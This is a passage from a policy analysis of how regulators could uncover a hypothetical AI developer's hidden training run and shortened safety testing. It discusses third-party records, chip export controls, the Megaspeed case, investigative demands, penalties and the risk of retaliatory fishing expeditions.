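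None of these agreements, as the companies and evaluators have described them, includes a right to inspect contracts or compute purchases. OpenAI's four agreements cover models, training runs, tests and safety documents. METR's access at Anthropic is broader, and its staff may well come across compute figures on internal systems. However, their access is for assessing risk and would not normally include an investor's side letter. Anthropic also gives compute information as an example of commercially sensitive material that it cannot publish, so METR might have to redact any figures it found.

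An evaluator in METR's position at Quillmere would have a fair chance of noticing the second training run if it could search the systems that held the logs. It might also learn that testing had stopped after three weeks, but not that the investor had asked for this. It would have no right to demand the investor's copy of the letter, the affiliates' invoices or the reseller's customer list.

Several US bills would place government evaluators inside AI developers, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Such a scheme should let evaluators give a regulator their full findings, and it should prevent a developer from ending their access because it dislikes those findings. The regulator could have an accountant examine the contracts and purchases under a skilled-person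 review, since model evaluators are rarely good at reading leases.

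## Records held by suppliers, lenders and companies abroad

Chipmakers, landlords and banks keep records of their dealings with Quillmere for their own billing, tax and insurance. Quillmere can decide what an evaluator sees and rehearse its answers for an investigator, but it does not control these records. A regulator can use them to check Quillmere's account, often before Quillmere learns of the inquiry.

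In the United States, the target of an investigation generally has no right to be warned when an agency subpoenas records from someone else. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien* (1984) that the SEC need not tell the people it is investigating about such subpoenas. Federal agencies often have to notify individuals before obtaining their bank records, but the privacy law that requires this does not protect corporations.

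A supplier may still warn Quillmere, because its contract requires it to or because it wants to keep a good customer. The regulator can ask the supplier not to, but it usually needs a court order or a specific law to forbid the warning. It should therefore approach the electricity company before the reseller, because the reseller would be hurt more by losing Quillmere's business.

### Who could confirm what

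| Third party | What its records could confirm | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Serial numbers of the affiliates' 24,000 chips, and who asked for technical support | Where the chips are now |
| Cloud company that supplied the reseller | That 16,000 chips ran together for ten weeks | Who was behind the reseller |
| Reseller abroad | Who ordered and paid for that capacity | What the customer ran on it |
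| Landlord | Who signed the affiliates' leases, and who guaranteed the rent | What the tenants did there |
| Electricity company | The load at each of the three sites | Whose work caused it |
| Lender | Ownership charts, guarantees, and lists of chips pledged as security | How heavily anyone used the chips |
| Auditor | Managers' signed statements about affiliates and side agreements | Whatever the managers hid |
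| Evaluator | The dates on which it could test the model | Why testing stopped |

Small details can be the most useful. If a Quillmere engineer emailed the chipmaker for help with a faulty server that an affiliate supposedly owns, that email connects Quillmere to the affiliate better than any register would.

The auditor could help with the side letter, because US auditing standards require managers of listed companies to confirm in writing that they have not hidden any written or oral side agreement from the auditor. If Quillmere's finance chief signed this statement, the regulator could compare it with the investor's copy of the letter. The evaluator's dates would show whether testing lasted twelve weeks or three.

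Third parties can also be wrong or dishonest. The investor and the rival share Quillmere's secrets, so their denials are weak evidence. No supplier can say much about the dinner between the two chief executives, although a restaurant's card receipt could prove that it took place.

### Finding the owner behind an affiliate

To connect the 24,000 chips to Quillmere, investigators have to find each affiliate's beneficial owner. They start with the company register, which names the directors and usually the direct shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, they look it up too, and continue until they reach a person or a listed company.

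Suppose Quillmere owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the affiliate that bought 9,000 chips. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36%, so a rule that covered only affiliates owned more than 50% might exclude this one. But Quillmere has a majority of the votes at both levels and can tell the affiliate what to do.

The affiliate with 8,000 chips is held by a nominee, someone who holds shares for another person. The affiliate with 7,000 chips belongs to an independent trust. Quillmere owns no part of this second affiliate, but has guaranteed its bank loan and has a contract to use all its chips. A search of shareholder records would not link either affiliate to Quillmere. The regulator would have to ask who financed the chips, who can use them and who bears the loss if an affiliate fails.

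Lenders have usually already asked who owns and controls a company. US banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, plus one person who controls it. These records are helpful, but the threshold is easy to exploit. If five people each own 20% of a company, the bank may record only its manager.

Regulators often can't trace a company's ownership across a border. Some countries keep no reliable ownership register, and others restrict who can see it. Singapore has a central register of companies' controllers that only public agencies can consult. The EU's Court of Justice ended general public access to such registers in 2022, although authorities can still use them. A foreign regulator normally has to ask a local one to search the register.

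### What US export-control officials can demand

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has most of the powers it needs to trace chips. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can inspect the books of anyone subject to the Act, subpoena records and compel testimony under oath. Its agents can carry out undercover investigations, execute warrants and make arrests. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

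Companies that export controlled goods must keep contracts, correspondence and payment records for five years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for these without a subpoena. The duty also covers foreign companies that re-export US-controlled chips, so a reseller abroad may have to give BIS these records even if it has no office in the United States.

BIS also carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether the goods are where they should be. It completed more than 1,500 checks in 2023, on goods ranging from machine tools to chips. But it has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and as of early 2025 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer could not have counted the AI chips in every large shipment, let alone returned to see whether they had moved.

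US officials have no right to enter a foreign building, so they depend on the local government to allow checks on buyers. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the buyer on a list that makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS would start moving the buyer to the Entity List, where exports require a licence that BIS usually refuses. That December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the first list because China had let the checks go ahead. Russia had not, so BIS moved several Russian companies to the Entity List.

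These powers exist to enforce export controls, and officials could not use them just because a domestic developer had hidden a training run. The law also keeps much of the information BIS collects confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. An AI regulator would need a clear legal right to receive that information.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most prominent test of these powers so far. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that it began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company backed by state investors. Megaspeed soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips.

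Critics accuse Megaspeed of sending servers to China, which would be illegal without a licence, and of renting out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. The legality of such rentals was much less clear before November 2026. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and prosecutors have not announced any charges against it.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). US officials visited a data centre run by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, that September and found some chips still boxed. They suspected the chips might be bound for China but had no firm proof, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, which summarised a *New York Times* investigation. The chips could also have been waiting for power or cooling.

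In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that such a request can reveal a reseller's dealings before the government contacts the reseller. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Neither department has published what the sales records or the inspection showed.

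Nvidia reported in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. But UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* also cited a *Financial Times* report that subsidiaries of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 and that Alibaba was its largest customer. Both accounts could be true, because a company can have no Chinese shareholders and still depend on a Chinese lender and customer, much like Quillmere's third affiliate.

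Nvidia's count of the chips is also in dispute. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of lying about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and referred to reports that some had turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This is only Warren's allegation. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were that day. The count would be far more useful if Nvidia had matched serial numbers with its sales records and then returned unannounced.

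Congress took much more interest after reports in autumn 2026 that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers complained that Huang kept answering "I do not recall" and told reporters that Teter had contradicted him. Questioning the two men separately at least gave the committees two accounts to compare.

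Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He acknowledged that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but blamed a long supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he told senators that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating it and its affiliates. He also said Teter had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after some shipment inspections were blocked. He testified that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", although he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, as IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?* reported.

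It is also unclear whether the no-sell list worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the *New York Times* found that Speedmatrix received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia has argued that Commerce permitted it to ship to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). If it did not, Nvidia left open the same gap that Quillmere's affiliates use.

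Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, but the rule contains no finding that diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains. Alibaba, whose subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions is one of the seven, called the subsidiary's inclusion a mistake and denied diverting any chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

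It is also unclear who slowed the case down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. More than two years passed between the first suspicions and the listing. Officials had the power to ask Nvidia for records and to enter Megaspeed's premises, but they seem to have been slow to decide how much evidence they needed before cutting off Megaspeed's supply.

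### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes sellers and data centres collect more of this evidence themselves. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are Chinese companies and companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

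BIS measures computing power in "total processing performance" (TPP), which for chips like the H100 is roughly the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit of 12 million. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to rentals far too small to train the most advanced models.

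A seller that wants to show it did not know about such customers must get information from the data centre on how it checks customers' identities. These checks must cover whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

Officials could obtain several kinds of records as a result:

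- The seller's file on the data centre, including its customer and ownership checks. BIS expects sellers to keep these and be able to produce them.
- The monthly reports on certain sales to five countries, which must also name each party's ultimate parent, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Licence applications from data centres that already serve such customers. These centres have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
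- Voluntary confessions. BIS argues that a 2023 rule already banned some of these rentals, and it has told companies that broke that rule to disclose it, as WilmerHale reports.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts renting them to a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

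A separate rule from January 2026 applies to chips that Commerce lets companies sell to China. Licence applicants must give BIS lists of intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk.

None of this would apply to Quillmere unless it had a parent company in one of the listed countries. If its 16,000 rented chips were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 253 million, more than 21 times the limit, but the limit applies only to restricted customers. The rule also excludes data centres in the United States and does not require anyone to keep logs of what the chips did.

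The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule. The requirements for chip sellers seem less open to legal challenge than those for rentals, since BIS has always regulated exports of the chips themselves.

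### Where a domestic order stops

The FTC can serve a civil investigative demand on a company abroad, but a US court will enforce it only if the company has enough ties to the United States. If Quillmere's reseller has no American office, customers or assets, it may be able to ignore the demand without penalty.

Regulators can sometimes get the same records from another source. A company under a court's authority generally has to produce documents it controls, wherever it keeps them, so Quillmere must hand over its own copy of the rental contract even if it is stored on a server in Malaysia. The cloud company that supplied the reseller may also have a US parent.

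Foreign law can forbid a company to hand over records. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though other legal grounds for a transfer may exist. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts can order disclosure despite a foreign ban, but should weigh the other country's interests.

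Mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it, avoids the conflict but is slow. A 2013 review for President Obama found that foreign requests to the United States for internet records took about ten months on average. The Megaspeed case suggests requests can also stall for other reasons. Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing servers, and two sources told reporters that Washington gave limited cooperation, according to RedState. Many treaties also cover only criminal cases, so they would be of little use to a civil AI regulator. Securities regulators have a separate agreement with more than 120 members for exchanging evidence, but AI regulators have nothing similar.

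### Auditors that risk their clients' listings

Some laws avoid these problems by making access to records a condition of doing business. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies that list shares in the United States. Chinese authorities would not let it fully inspect audit firms in China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company listed in New York, turned out to have invented more than $300 million in sales.

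Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. If a foreign government kept the PCAOB from inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, US exchanges would have to stop trading the company's shares. Congress later cut the period to two years. The threat of a trading ban gave more than 200 Chinese companies good reason to press their own government for a solution.

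In August 2022 China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and question staff. However, Chinese officials took part in the interviews and passed on the documents. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. In December the PCAOB announced that it had full access, which removed the immediate threat of delisting.

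PCAOB inspectors found major deficiencies in all four of the audits they examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. In 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7.9 million, mostly over cheating in internal training tests. Access still depends on cooperation from China, so the PCAOB reassesses it every year. It also depends on American politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

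China resisted these inspections for years and agreed to them only once its companies faced a deadline for delisting. An AI regulator that only asks for cooperation should expect a similar delay.

### Banks that risk their dollar accounts

Foreign banks need accounts at American banks, called correspondent accounts, to make payments in dollars. Since 2001 the Treasury and the Attorney General have been able to subpoena a foreign bank with such an account for records related to that account. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 extended this power to records of any account at the bank, including accounts that have never held dollars. The records must concern a US criminal investigation, a money-laundering inquiry or a civil forfeiture case.

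The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the subpoena. It can ask a US court to cancel or narrow the subpoena, but a conflict with foreign secrecy law cannot be the only reason. If the bank neither complies nor goes to court, officials can order American banks to close its account within ten business days. The bank can also face penalties of up to $50,000 a day.

A federal appeals court had already upheld the use of the older power in 2019, when it affirmed contempt fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through treaty channels, but the court accepted that those channels had often failed. Although one of the banks had no US branch, its correspondent accounts were enough to give the court jurisdiction.

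This power would be very useful against Quillmere's reseller, because payment records could show that Quillmere had funded the 16,000 chips, and the bank would have to keep the request secret. However, a civil AI regulator could not use the power itself and would have to persuade prosecutors that the hidden training run involved a crime.

### Could chip sales carry the same condition?

| | Foreign auditors | Foreign banks | Chips or cloud capacity |
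|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign side would lose | Clients' US listings | Dollar accounts | New chips, support or capacity |
| Records available | Audit papers and staff interviews | Records of any account at the bank | Owners, customers and usage, if the law required them |
| Trigger | Regular inspections | Mainly criminal and money-laundering cases | A large purchase or rental |
| Speed of the penalty | Two years | Ten business days | Immediate for cloud; slow for chips already delivered |

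The November 2026 rule already works partly like this, because a data-centre operator that will not identify its customers may lose its chip supply. Private suppliers impose conditions too. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

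A law on AI safety could require any buyer of enough chips for a large training run to name its ultimate owners, keep customer and usage records for five years, and produce them within 30 days of a request. Resellers would have to put the same terms in their own contracts. If Quillmere's reseller refused to name its customer, the reseller's supplier would have to stop selling to it.

The condition would be easier to enforce through cloud access than through chip sales. A provider can end a rental the day a customer stops cooperating, whereas a chip keeps working for years afterward. The seller could withhold replacements and technical support, but a developer that needed only one more training run might accept that.

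The main objection is that buyers would turn to other suppliers. Chinese makers of AI chips would gain from any rule that made American chips harder to use, and the buyers most likely to switch are the ones a regulator most wants to watch. This is a good argument against broad conditions but a weaker one against a duty to keep records, because an honest buyer would lose much more by switching to slower or scarcer chips than by naming its owners. The condition would become harder to enforce as foreign chips improved, so a regulator should try to persuade other chip-producing countries to adopt it early.

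Foreign governments might also object to an American agency reading their companies' records, and could demand the same access to American developers. The agreement with China suggests a compromise in which the local regulator collects the records and passes them on. The regulator should have a fixed deadline, and new sales should stop automatically if it passes, since Quillmere could finish another training run while two governments argued over a request.

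## Enforcing a demand and challenging it in court

If the FTC sends Quillmere a civil investigative demand (CID) for the side letter and Quillmere does not answer, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order the company to comply. It cannot fine Quillmere for not answering or send anyone to collect the letter. Until the judge issues an order, Quillmere faces little expense beyond its lawyers' fees.

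### From refusal to contempt

Most disputes begin with a call between the company and agency staff. FTC rules require a company to confer with staff, usually within 14 days, and the agency will not consider a later objection that the company did not raise in those talks. The FTC advises companies to bring people who know the records and to give specific facts about the work involved. Quillmere's lawyers might say that searching 200 employees' messages would take four months, and staff might agree to 15 employees and six weeks.

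If the talks fail, Quillmere can petition the commissioners within its 20-day limit, and they then have 40 days to rule. They usually deny such petitions, which challenge their own agency's demands. A company that still does not comply risks a court case within 30 days of the ruling.

Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025) reproduce the papers from one dispute that reached court. The FTC rejected a petition from Leader Automotive, a group of car dealers, and then asked a court to enforce the demand. The judge decides only whether the company must answer, not whether it broke any other law. If Quillmere also ignored the judge's order, it would be in contempt of court. The judge could fine it every day until it complied, or jail an executive who had the letter and refused to produce it.

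These steps can take 90 days before a judge sees the case, and the court may need several more months. Quillmere's investor can cut safety testing to three weeks, so the model could be on sale long before anyone outside the two companies reads the letter.

A Section 6(b) order carries a daily penalty for noncompliance, which was $100 in 1950 and is now roughly $700. A year of penalties would total about $250,000, less than some AI developers pay one engineer annually. The penalty starts only after the FTC sends a notice of default and waits 30 days, and the FTC must sue to collect it.

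### Suing without the documents

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned companies not to rely on these delays. Vasant (2026), in *US FTC’s Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*, reported that Ferguson will sue a company that ignores a CID if the agency already has enough evidence that the company broke the law. Otherwise, the FTC will enforce the demand first. He complained that some companies hand over documents in small batches or make "pretty specious privilege claims", and said he is more willing to settle with companies that answer honestly.

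Ferguson's example was Amazon, which the FTC had sued over how it signed customers up for its Prime subscription. In 2025, the FTC told the judge that Amazon had wrongly claimed legal privilege to hide damaging documents. The judge gave the FTC 90 days to gather evidence about those documents and barred Amazon from using them in its defence. Amazon settled the case that September for $2.5 billion.

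Ferguson's threat is credible when the FTC can build a case from advertisements, customer complaints or other companies' files. It is much weaker against Quillmere, because the side letter is the main evidence. But if the FTC had enough evidence to sue over something else, such as false claims about safeguards, a judge could order Quillmere to produce documents relevant to that case and punish it for withholding them.

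### The Morton Salt test

Judges decide whether to enforce a demand using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered 20 salt producers to stop certain pricing and marketing practices, and the companies had reported that they had complied. More than four years later, the FTC ordered new and much more detailed reports, though it had no evidence that any company had resumed the practices. Some producers complied, but Morton Salt and International Salt refused.

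The Court ruled for the FTC. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or just to make sure nobody has committed one. An agency's demand is valid if the agency has authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

Suppose a regulator investigating Quillmere's second training run demands "all compute contracts". A regulator that enforces Quillmere's duty to report large runs clearly has authority to ask for them, but the FTC, in a consumer protection case, would first have to link the contracts to misleading claims.

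The wording is the weakest part of the demand. "Compute contracts" could include an engineer's $50 cloud account, and the phrase sets no date range. A judge would probably tell the regulator to narrow the wording rather than reject the demand. The regulator could instead ask for every contract since January of the previous year that gave Quillmere, or any company it controls or finances, the use of more than 1,000 AI chips.

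Relevance would be fairly easy to show. Even contracts for chips that serve customers are relevant, because the regulator cannot work out which chips did the training until it has seen all the contracts. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961) that breadth alone does not justify refusing relevant material, which would weaken any objection from Quillmere that the demand is too broad. Quillmere would have a better argument against handing over contracts that ended before the training run began.

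Quillmere would also need evidence of how much work compliance would take. The two salt companies never asked the FTC to narrow its order, and the Court said it could not assume that the work would be excessive. If Quillmere has 60 large contracts, its lawyers could collect them in a few days, and a judge would be unlikely to find the demand too burdensome.

### Fines without a court order

The European Commission and the UK's CMA can themselves set a deadline for answering a demand, decide that a company has missed it and impose a fine. The company can then challenge the fine in court.

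The CMA could previously fine a company no more than £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, which was too little to matter to a large company. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised the limits to 1% of worldwide annual turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day the failure continues. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, that is $400 million plus about $5.5 million a day. The Commission has similar limits.

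The table compares the highest penalties for different kinds of non-compliance. It includes the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, under which the communications regulator Ofcom oversees social media, search engines and some other online services.

| | EU competition law | UK competition law | UK Online Safety Act | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1% of yearly turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover until the company answers a binding request | 1% of yearly turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover | £18 million or 10% of yearly revenue, whichever is greater; criminal fines for the company and a named manager | CID: nothing until a court orders compliance. Section 6(b) order: about $700 a day after notice |
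| Delay | As for silence, once the deadline passes | As for silence, unless the company has a reasonable excuse | As for silence | As for silence, though staff often agree to extensions |
| Falsehood | 1% of yearly turnover | 1% of yearly turnover, or two years in prison for an individual | Two years in prison | Five years in prison |
| Destruction | 1% of yearly turnover | 1% of yearly turnover, or two years in prison for an individual | Two years in prison | Twenty years in prison, if the person meant to obstruct an investigation |

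US law punishes people severely for lying or shredding documents but treats companies that openly refuse a demand very mildly. This makes some sense, because an open refusal lets a judge check whether the demand was lawful. But a company with a hopeless case has almost as much reason to fight as one with a good case. A daily penalty could fix this if it ran from the date the judge rejected the company's objections, or from the original deadline if they were frivolous.

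Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager who will answer for its response to an information notice. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving a false answer, a manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it commits an offence too. Personal liability is useful because shareholders pay a company's fines, while the executive who decided to hide something may have collected a bonus for it. But a frightened manager may send the regulator everything, including thousands of documents it did not want.

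These fines have little effect if the regulator cannot collect them. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day, for ignoring its requests. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, and its lawyers had said it would not pay.

### WhatsApp, Giphy and the unsaved messages

When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it twice told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission approved the deal. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that such linking had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. It fined Facebook €110 million in 2017. The approval stood because it did not depend on the false answers. Facebook said the errors were unintentional.

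The fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's turnover in the previous year. The Commission learned of the problem because WhatsApp publicly changed its privacy policy. Quillmere has no reason to announce its side letter, so a regulator could not expect to learn of it the same way.

The second case concerned Giphy, a library of short animated images that Facebook, now Meta, bought in 2020. While the CMA examined the deal, it ordered Facebook to keep the two businesses separate and to report regularly on its compliance. Facebook left out much of the required information despite repeated warnings. In October 2021 the CMA fined it £50 million for these omissions and £500,000 for twice changing its chief compliance officer without permission. In 2022 the CMA fined Meta another £1.5 million for not telling it promptly that key staff were leaving.

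The CMA punished Facebook for the missing reports because, without them, it could not check whether Facebook had secretly merged the two businesses. It did not have to prove that a merger had happened. An AI regulator could use the same approach with a developer that agrees to twelve weeks of testing and then stops sending progress reports.

US securities regulators have penalized companies for failing to keep records. Brokers must save their business communications, but many of their staff used WhatsApp or text messages on personal phones, and the firms didn't save those messages. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business paid the SEC $125 million and admitted that even the managers who were supposed to enforce the rule had broken it. The firm had also answered SEC demands in other investigations without searching those phones. By early 2025 the SEC had collected more than $2 billion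 from over 100 firms in similar cases. One firm, Qatalyst Partners, reported itself, fixed the problem and paid no penalty.

In these cases, the SEC did not need to show that any missing message concealed a fraud. Some SEC commissioners objected that the agency was demanding near-perfect compliance from firms that were making a real effort. The objection is reasonable, and an AI law would not need to cover every employee. It could require developers to save the work messages of perhaps 50 people who decide on testing, releases and incident reports. If Quillmere's chief executive texted a colleague about the dinner with the rival, failing to save the message would then be an offence.

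### When hiding pays

A simple model compares what a company gains by hiding something with what it can expect to lose:

Hiding pays if benefit > chance of detection × penalty

The table assumes a hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion and a 30% chance that the regulator catches it. It compares two possible penalties with what the developer would pay if fined the same share of turnover as in the WhatsApp and Giphy cases.

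| Penalty | Amount if caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $27 million |
| Same share as Giphy (0.08%) | $32 million | $10 million |
| Same share as WhatsApp (0.44%) | $176 million | $53 million |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $360 million |

If releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million, hiding is profitable in every case except the last. With the daily penalty, it would be profitable even if the regulator were certain to find out, because the total penalty is smaller than the benefit. With the 3% fine, it becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 8%.

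The daily penalty of $1 million is still a good way to end an open refusal, because the regulator always knows when a company has failed to answer, and the company owes more each day until it does. The penalty is a poor deterrent to false answers, which the regulator may discover years later or never.

The model leaves out legal fees, lost customers, a falling share price and the possibility that an executive goes to prison, all of which make hiding less attractive. It also assumes that the regulator imposes the full 3%, although the two real fines were much smaller. Companies may misjudge the chance of detection, and they benefit now but pay the fine years later, when the person who made the decision may have left. The model also leaves out harm to the public, which could be far larger than the developer's gain.

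Fines capped at a percentage of turnover work badly against young companies. Under a 3% cap, a developer with $50 million in turnover and $5 billion from investors would face a maximum fine of $1.5 million. A law can avoid this by setting the maximum at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is greater.

### Fishing expeditions and their cost

Stronger penalties also make it easier for officials to intimidate someone who has done nothing wrong, and the Morton Salt test does little to prevent this. The Supreme Court ruled against the salt companies even after assuming, for the sake of argument, that they were right to call the demand a "fishing expedition". Regulators often need the freedom to demand records before they have evidence of a violation, because a well-hidden one leaves no evidence that could justify a search. But an official who dislikes a company can use the same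 freedom to look through its files for anything embarrassing.

Complying with even a lawful demand can be expensive. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, produced more than 41,000 pages for the FTC and took part in at least ten meetings to avoid a court fight. FTC staff then asked for more. The largest AI developers have legal departments for this work, but a chip reseller with 20 employees and most research nonprofits do not.

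Regulators could start by requesting only the few most important documents, as they could with Quillmere's contracts. They could also pay some of the costs for small companies that are only witnesses. In ordinary US lawsuits, a judge who enforces a subpoena must protect outsiders from significant expense, and an AI law could give them the same protection when an agency makes the demand.

### Media Matters v. FTC

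Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the news media, reported in 2023 that ads for major brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's platform X. Several large advertisers paused their spending there. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a CID in an investigation of whether it had colluded with advertisers. An agreement among competing companies to boycott a platform can break antitrust law, so this was a legitimate subject for the agency to investigate.

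The FTC's demand to Media Matters covered much more than a possible boycott. According to the D.C. Circuit's order (2025), it included every study of social media advertising that Media Matters had conducted or paid for, the data and code needed to repeat each study, and budgets and financial statements. Media Matters sued, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting.

The recipient of a federal demand normally cannot challenge it until the agency goes to court, but judges in Washington, D.C. had already allowed earlier challenges on free-speech grounds, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment explains. In August 2025 a district judge found that the FTC's demand to Media Matters was probably retaliation and blocked it. The appeals court voted two to one against suspending that decision. The majority pointed out that the demand did not state which law Media Matters might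 have broken or what conduct the FTC was investigating. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called such an early injunction "almost unheard of".

The FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026. It also dropped its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites. The agency said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issues. Media Matters ended its case on May 4, after the FTC confirmed that the group was not currently a target and agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. This was a clear win for Media Matters, but it took almost a year, and the appeals court never gave a final ruling on retaliation.

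AI evaluators could face the same kind of pressure, although nothing public suggests that the FTC wants to punish METR for its findings. If the agency asked for all of METR's messages with journalists, donors and critics of the government, and not just its records of one incident, the request would look much more like the Media Matters demand. Other evaluators might respond by publishing less.

### The First Choice case

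First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit in New Jersey, counsels pregnant women against abortion. In 2023 the state's attorney general, a Democrat, subpoenaed it while investigating whether its marketing misled patients into thinking it offered abortions. The subpoena covered 28 categories of documents, including many donors' names, phone numbers and employers.

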